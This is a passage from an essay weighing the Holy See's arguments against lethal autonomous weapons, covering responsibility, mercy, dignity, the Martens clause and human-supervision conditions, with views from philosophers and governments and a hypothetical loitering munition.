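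Drones illustrate the test. The bishops' conference praises the World Food Programme for using them to deliver aid and find routes for convoys, but wants new treaties on armed drones. The basic machine may be much the same, so the judgement depends largely on its use. But if technology is not neutral, design matters too, because engineers who build a drone to find and attack people have already decided a good deal about how its owner will use it.

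Governments can accept the test and still disagree about the result. A state might argue that an anti-satellite weapon serves the common good by deterring attacks on satellites that everyone uses. The Holy See's reference to "humanity" rules out arguments based purely on national advantage, but not the claim that deterrence benefits everyone. Diplomats would still have to agree on what the weapon is likely to do, and then write a verifiable rule.

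Different technologies also need different rules. The Holy See asks for human supervision of autonomous weapons because it objects to machines making decisions that belong to people. Supervision would not make a biological weapon acceptable, since a disease can spread beyond its target even if a responsible officer releases it, and it would not prevent debris when someone deliberately destroys a satellite. In those two cases, the Holy See wanted limits on what people may do with the technology, however closely they control it.

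## Do the arguments from human control and human dignity hold?

Four arguments support the Holy See's view that only people should make decisions to kill: a machine cannot bear moral responsibility, the law of war calls for human judgement, being killed by a machine's decision violates a person's dignity, and remote killing makes war easier while other countries copy the weapons. The arguments from responsibility and judgement make a good case for strict limits on autonomous weapons, but a weaker one for banning them all. Only the dignity argument would rule out a machine that never made a mistake, and it depends on a premise that several governments reject.

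Nearly all of this argument predates Nwachukwu. The quoted parts of his March 2023 speech to the GGE are about the spread and testing of weapons. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales describes the speech as "reaffirming" that a weapon can never be morally responsible, so he may have made the point in a passage it does not quote. He came closest to the dignity argument three days earlier at the Human Rights Council, when he said that "no one can claim rights over the life of another human being", but he was talking about the death penalty. That principle also applies to a soldier who kills, and Catholic teaching allows governments to defend themselves. The case against autonomous weapons therefore needs a further premise, that even a permissible killing must be a human act. Archbishops Tomasi and Jurkovič argued for that premise before Nwachukwu arrived in Geneva.

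### Moral responsibility

The argument has three premises:

1. Only someone who can answer morally for a killing may decide to carry it out.
2. A machine can never answer for anything.
3. Once launched, an autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.

It follows that armies may not use one to kill people.

The Holy See has mostly defended the second premise. Mauri reports that in November 2017 Jurkovič told the GGE that a machine is "only a complex set of circuits" and warned against giving robots legal personality. Two of his staff, Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, used almost the same words in their editorial for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (2017), a collection on military robots. They reasoned that people are responsible because they are the source of their acts and can answer for them. Acheson and Pytlak (2022)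 report in *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability* that almost every delegation that took part in the GGE chair's informal online talks in June 2022, during Nwachukwu's posting, also said responsibility lies with humans.

The third premise is weaker. If a machine is only circuits, it is odd to say that it decides anything, and a commander can reply that the decision came at launch. Archbishop Balestrero addressed this difficulty in August 2024 with a distinction from Pope Francis. A machine makes a "choice" when an algorithm picks one of several options, while a human being can also make a "decision", which takes account of the values at stake and the duties that follow from them. In those terms, an autonomous weapon makes a choice that kills someone without anyone having made a decision about that person.

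Balestrero's version is better because it does not attribute to the machine powers that the Holy See says it lacks. It only partly addresses the case of the commander, who weighed values and duties before launch, but for a type of target rather than a particular person. The disagreement is about whether a decision made in advance about a type of target covers everyone the weapon then kills.

Since Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), philosophers have argued over who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. Sparrow held that armies can fight justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths they cause, and he found no one who could be. The programmers may have warned that the system could err, the commander could not predict its choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Tomasi similarly complained of an "accountability vacuum" in 2014. Johannes Himmelreich replied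 in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders have enough control over the harm such a weapon causes to be responsible for it. Israel argued much the same in June 2022, saying that responsibility applies to the decision to use a weapon. The United States added that a weapon's logs could help investigators.

These replies work if the commander can foresee roughly what the weapon will do, but they fail if the weapon changes its targeting criteria during use. The Red Cross recommended banning such weapons in the same talks. Responsibility for accidents is harder to assign. The United States said that some accidental civilian deaths are "tragic and unavoidable" and do not necessarily break the law. After such a death, logs might show exactly what happened without identifying anyone to blame, although that is also true of many accidents with ordinary weapons. The argument therefore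 supports a ban on unpredictable weapons and clear duties for commanders who use predictable ones. The Holy See wants more than that, and according to Mauri it would object even if investigators could always assign responsibility correctly.

### Judgement and mercy

In a May 2014 speech, which Vatican Radio published in full, Tomasi said that well-programmed machines could not replace people in decisions over life and death. He said such decisions call for "compassion and insight", qualities that are "neither replaceable nor programmable". The two qualities need separate treatment, because better engineering might supply something like insight.

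Insight matters because the law of war is hard to apply. Tomasi said that telling a fighter from a civilian, or weighing military gain against suffering, is not just a matter of programming. The Holy See's 2015 working paper added that soldiers develop prudence through experience and can depart from the letter of a rule to protect its purpose. In April 2018 Jurkovič warned that a machine might accept conduct that is immoral but that no rule prohibits. A soldier might hold fire on a frightened teenager who has picked up a rifle and seems about to drop it, even if the law would allow the shot.

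The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known opposing case in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that a robot does not need to protect its own life, so it can wait before it fires, and that it does not panic or take revenge. He cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He also designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed strike against coded rules and blocks any that break them. Tomasi used the same phrase in 2014 and said such a device would not be enough "even if possible".

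The bishops' conference concedes that autonomous weapons may be more precise, kill fewer civilians and reduce the role of fear and vengeance, but says these benefits "do not override" the need for human supervision. This dismisses the benefits too quickly. If a supervised weapon kills more civilians than an unsupervised one would, the Holy See should explain to their families what purpose the supervision served.

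It could answer that the benefit is unproven, since Arkin compared real soldiers with robots nobody had built yet. But Mauri points out that objections based on what technology cannot yet do are temporary, and this one has already weakened. Tomasi was talking about programmed rules, whereas newer systems learn from examples and can respond to patterns no programmer wrote down. Learning also makes a weapon's behavior harder for an operator to predict, which brings back the problem of responsibility.

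Better engineering does not answer the point about compassion. Tomasi cited studies of soldiers' experiences as evidence that people are naturally averse to killing and sometimes act on this in battle. A machine aborts an attack only if one of its programmed conditions changes. Mauri accepts the difference but notes that the law does not require human soldiers to spare a lawful target either, so mercy is a moral reason against the weapons, not a legal one. Soldiers' emotions also lead to atrocities, and Tomasi offered no evidence that soldiers save more people out of mercy than they kill out of fear and anger. Abi Ghanem and Saldi want to keep "a certain space" in war where people can still see an enemy as a brother or sister. They say its value goes beyond usefulness, so their argument does not depend on how many lives mercy saves.

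### Dignity

The Holy See objects even in a case Mauri gives where the practical objections don't apply. An autonomous weapon attacks an enemy combatant, whom the law allows soldiers to kill. It identifies him correctly, takes the required precautions and does no excessive harm to civilians, and it is clear who is responsible.

Its reasoning starts from the equal worth of every person, which an enemy keeps even when it is permissible to kill him. Whoever kills him must therefore be able to recognise him as a person. A machine can't do this, because to a machine a human being is only "a set of numbers among others", as Jurkovič put it in 2017. Killing a combatant with an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs him even though it is lawful.

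Others reached similar conclusions, some without the theology. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines have neither morality nor mortality and should not have the power of life and death over people. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that nobody may give a machine the authority to kill unless a person judges each use of force to be legitimate. Fifteen faith-based organisations told a GGE meeting that "digital dehumanisation" offends all who believe in human dignity, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road*.

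One difficulty is that bombs and mines do not recognise people either. The Holy See is consistent about mines, which it also wants to ban, and it cited human dignity when it joined the treaty against cluster munitions. But it doesn't call for a ban on artillery, even though gunners who shell a map reference may never see the people they kill. It could reply that the gunners at least decided that someone was there to attack. This reply helps only a little, because a barrage also kills people the gunners never considered.

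In June 2022 the United States made the related point that some weapons already select and attack targets, and that "no one" calls them incompatible with dignity. The Red Cross answered that a system that shoots down missiles differs from one that selects human beings. This is a good answer, but it justifies only a narrower ban. The Jesuit scholastic and aid worker Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, calls for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the others.

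Dignity may also be too vague for a treaty. Japan said in June 2022 that cultures interpret ethics differently, and Italy worried about adding "immeasurable" elements to the law. Amanda Sharkey, who has written widely on robot ethics, argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) that dignity has several meanings and that autonomous weapons do not clearly offend against it more than other weapons do. She opposed the weapons but thought campaigners should not rely on dignity alone.

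Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect* (2016) and found the argument weaker than its supporters believed. The argument's strongest form works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is merely a tool, whether its use insults the victim depends on convention, as respect for the dead partly does. Sparrow still thought this was enough to justify a ban. That seems right for people who share the convention, but a government that doesn't share it has little reason to agree.

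### The appeal to public conscience

The Holy See uses the Martens clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty on the laws of war, to turn its moral objection into a legal one. Under the clause, civilians and fighters in cases no treaty covers remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". It therefore counts against the assumption that whatever no treaty forbids is lawful in war. The CCW's preamble repeats the clause. The Holy See first invoked it by name in discussing autonomous weapons in August 2018, and OC Catholic reports that Jurkovič asked in March 2019 how the weapons could respond to humanity and conscience at all.

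Governments opposed to a treaty resist this step. France said in June 2022 that ethics cannot be "imposed" on the legal order, while the United States called ethics a "useful supplement" to law. The French objection is too broad, because the clause is already part of the law and refers directly to humanity and conscience. But the clause does not settle what public conscience requires. Balestrero pointed to an April 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna as a sign of growing public concern, but such conferences attract people who are already worried.

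Mauri's example of the crossbow also suggests caution. A Church council banned it in 1139. The weapon needed little training and let peasants shoot down knights, which Mauri says the chivalric society of the time found intolerable. Powerful people can mistake a threat to their own position for an offence against morality. The Martens clause gives governments a good reason to negotiate a rule on autonomous weapons, but it is probably too open-ended to serve as the rule itself.

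### Distance and spread

Tomasi discussed drones and autonomous weapons together from the start. In *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi* (2013), he called them distinct but said they had much the same humanitarian implications. He worried that drone operators, who make decisions on a screen about people thousands of kilometres away, might lack the training or time to deliberate, and that the work also harmed the operators. The next year he argued that going to war does a government less political damage at home if it loses no soldiers, which removes a reason to hesitate. In 2024 the Holy See's New York mission likewise said that remote control had lessened people's sense of the devastation and of their own responsibility.

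But distance is a poor reason to single out autonomy. A drone pilot on another continent can still choose every target, and a soldier can launch an autonomous weapon from nearby. The political argument applies equally to cruise missiles, and Tomasi accepted that governments may legitimately reduce the risk to their own forces. Abi Ghanem and Saldi add that robots would not fight only each other, because each side would look for the enemy's weak point, which is always human life.

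The argument about spread is the one Nwachukwu made himself. Tomasi had warned that weapons "from crossbows to drones" give their inventors only a temporary advantage, and he wanted governments to act early, as they had with blinding lasers, which the CCW banned before armies used them widely. ICRC (2026) makes the same comparison and warns that widespread use would make the risks far harder to contain. But if armies were already using such weapons in several wars, as Nwachukwu said in 2023, the comparison with blinding lasers fits less well. His evidence makes a treaty more urgent but harder to get, because governments would have to give up weapons they already find useful.

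Because autonomous weapons are easy to copy, each government also has a reason not to give them up alone. The risk that they will spread therefore supports a mutual ban that governments can verify, but adds little to the case for one country giving them up by itself.

### The three conditions in practice

The 2021 working paper bases three conditions for human supervision on these concerns, which Monsignor Putzer explained to the CCW that December. "Adequate" supervision puts a human operator in charge of ensuring that the weapon's use complies with law and ethics. "Meaningful" supervision, in the bishops' summary, requires human input at every stage of research, development and use. "Consistent" supervision means that the weapon can never contradict what people have prescribed.

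A hypothetical case shows how much these conditions decide. An officer launches a loitering munition, a kamikaze drone that circles until it finds a target. The officer sets it to search a valley for forty minutes and attack armoured vehicles. It compares its camera images with stored profiles and dives on the first match, without anyone approving the strike. There is a village at one end of the valley, and enemy jamming may cut the radio link.

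If the officer instead had to confirm each target on a screen, the supervision would probably be adequate. Without that confirmation, the Holy See's texts and the volume its staff introduced lead to different conclusions. Dominique Lambert, a Belgian professor who wrote the main report in the Caritas in Veritate Foundation volume, describes "indirect" supervision, in which a person sets the area and the permitted actions, and programs the machine to stop or return to direct control. The munition might meet that standard if the officer kept it well away from the village. It would fail the Holy See's 2016 test, because jamming could prevent anyone from calling it off and a valley in wartime is not "perfectly circumscribed and known".

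The US position is looser. In a March 2026 paper quoted in ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*, the Defense Department said that human judgement over force "does not require manual human control of the weapon system", only broader involvement in how, when, where and why forces use the weapon. The officer made all those choices at launch. But if a tank crew then signals that it is surrendering, the law protects it from attack. An officer watching the video could stop the strike, whereas the munition only recognises a tank.

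The condition of human input at every stage is easy to meet. Engineers built the munition, testers approved it and an officer launched it, as people do with almost any weapon. But Zengarini quotes Putzer himself as saying that "reference to the human person" must guide research, development and use, even where no specific law applies. That standard requires more than a person's involvement, but an inspector would find it hard to check.

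The ban on contradicting the operator would exclude a munition that could leave the valley or rewrite its own list of targets. It is less clear whether the ban would exclude one that could mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. The officer certainly did not order an attack on a school bus, but Putzer spoke of contradicting "the main purpose or result" that a human authority had set, and the munition would still be following its assigned purpose when it made the mistake. The ban would exclude every autonomous weapon if any possible error counted as a capacity to contradict, but it would allow most of them if only deliberate departures counted.

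None of the three conditions sets a maximum search time or area, though both affect how much can change between launch and attack. Automated Decision Research's *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023) has a separate section on limits on time and space. A treaty could allow the officer to set the munition to search an empty valley for five minutes but not a populated one for forty, and inspectors could check the settings.

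Narrowing the ban to weapons that target people would not resolve this case either. The munition is designed to detect vehicles, so a government could say that it attacks objects, but it kills the crew inside without identifying them as people. If the dignity argument is sound, it applies to the crew as well.
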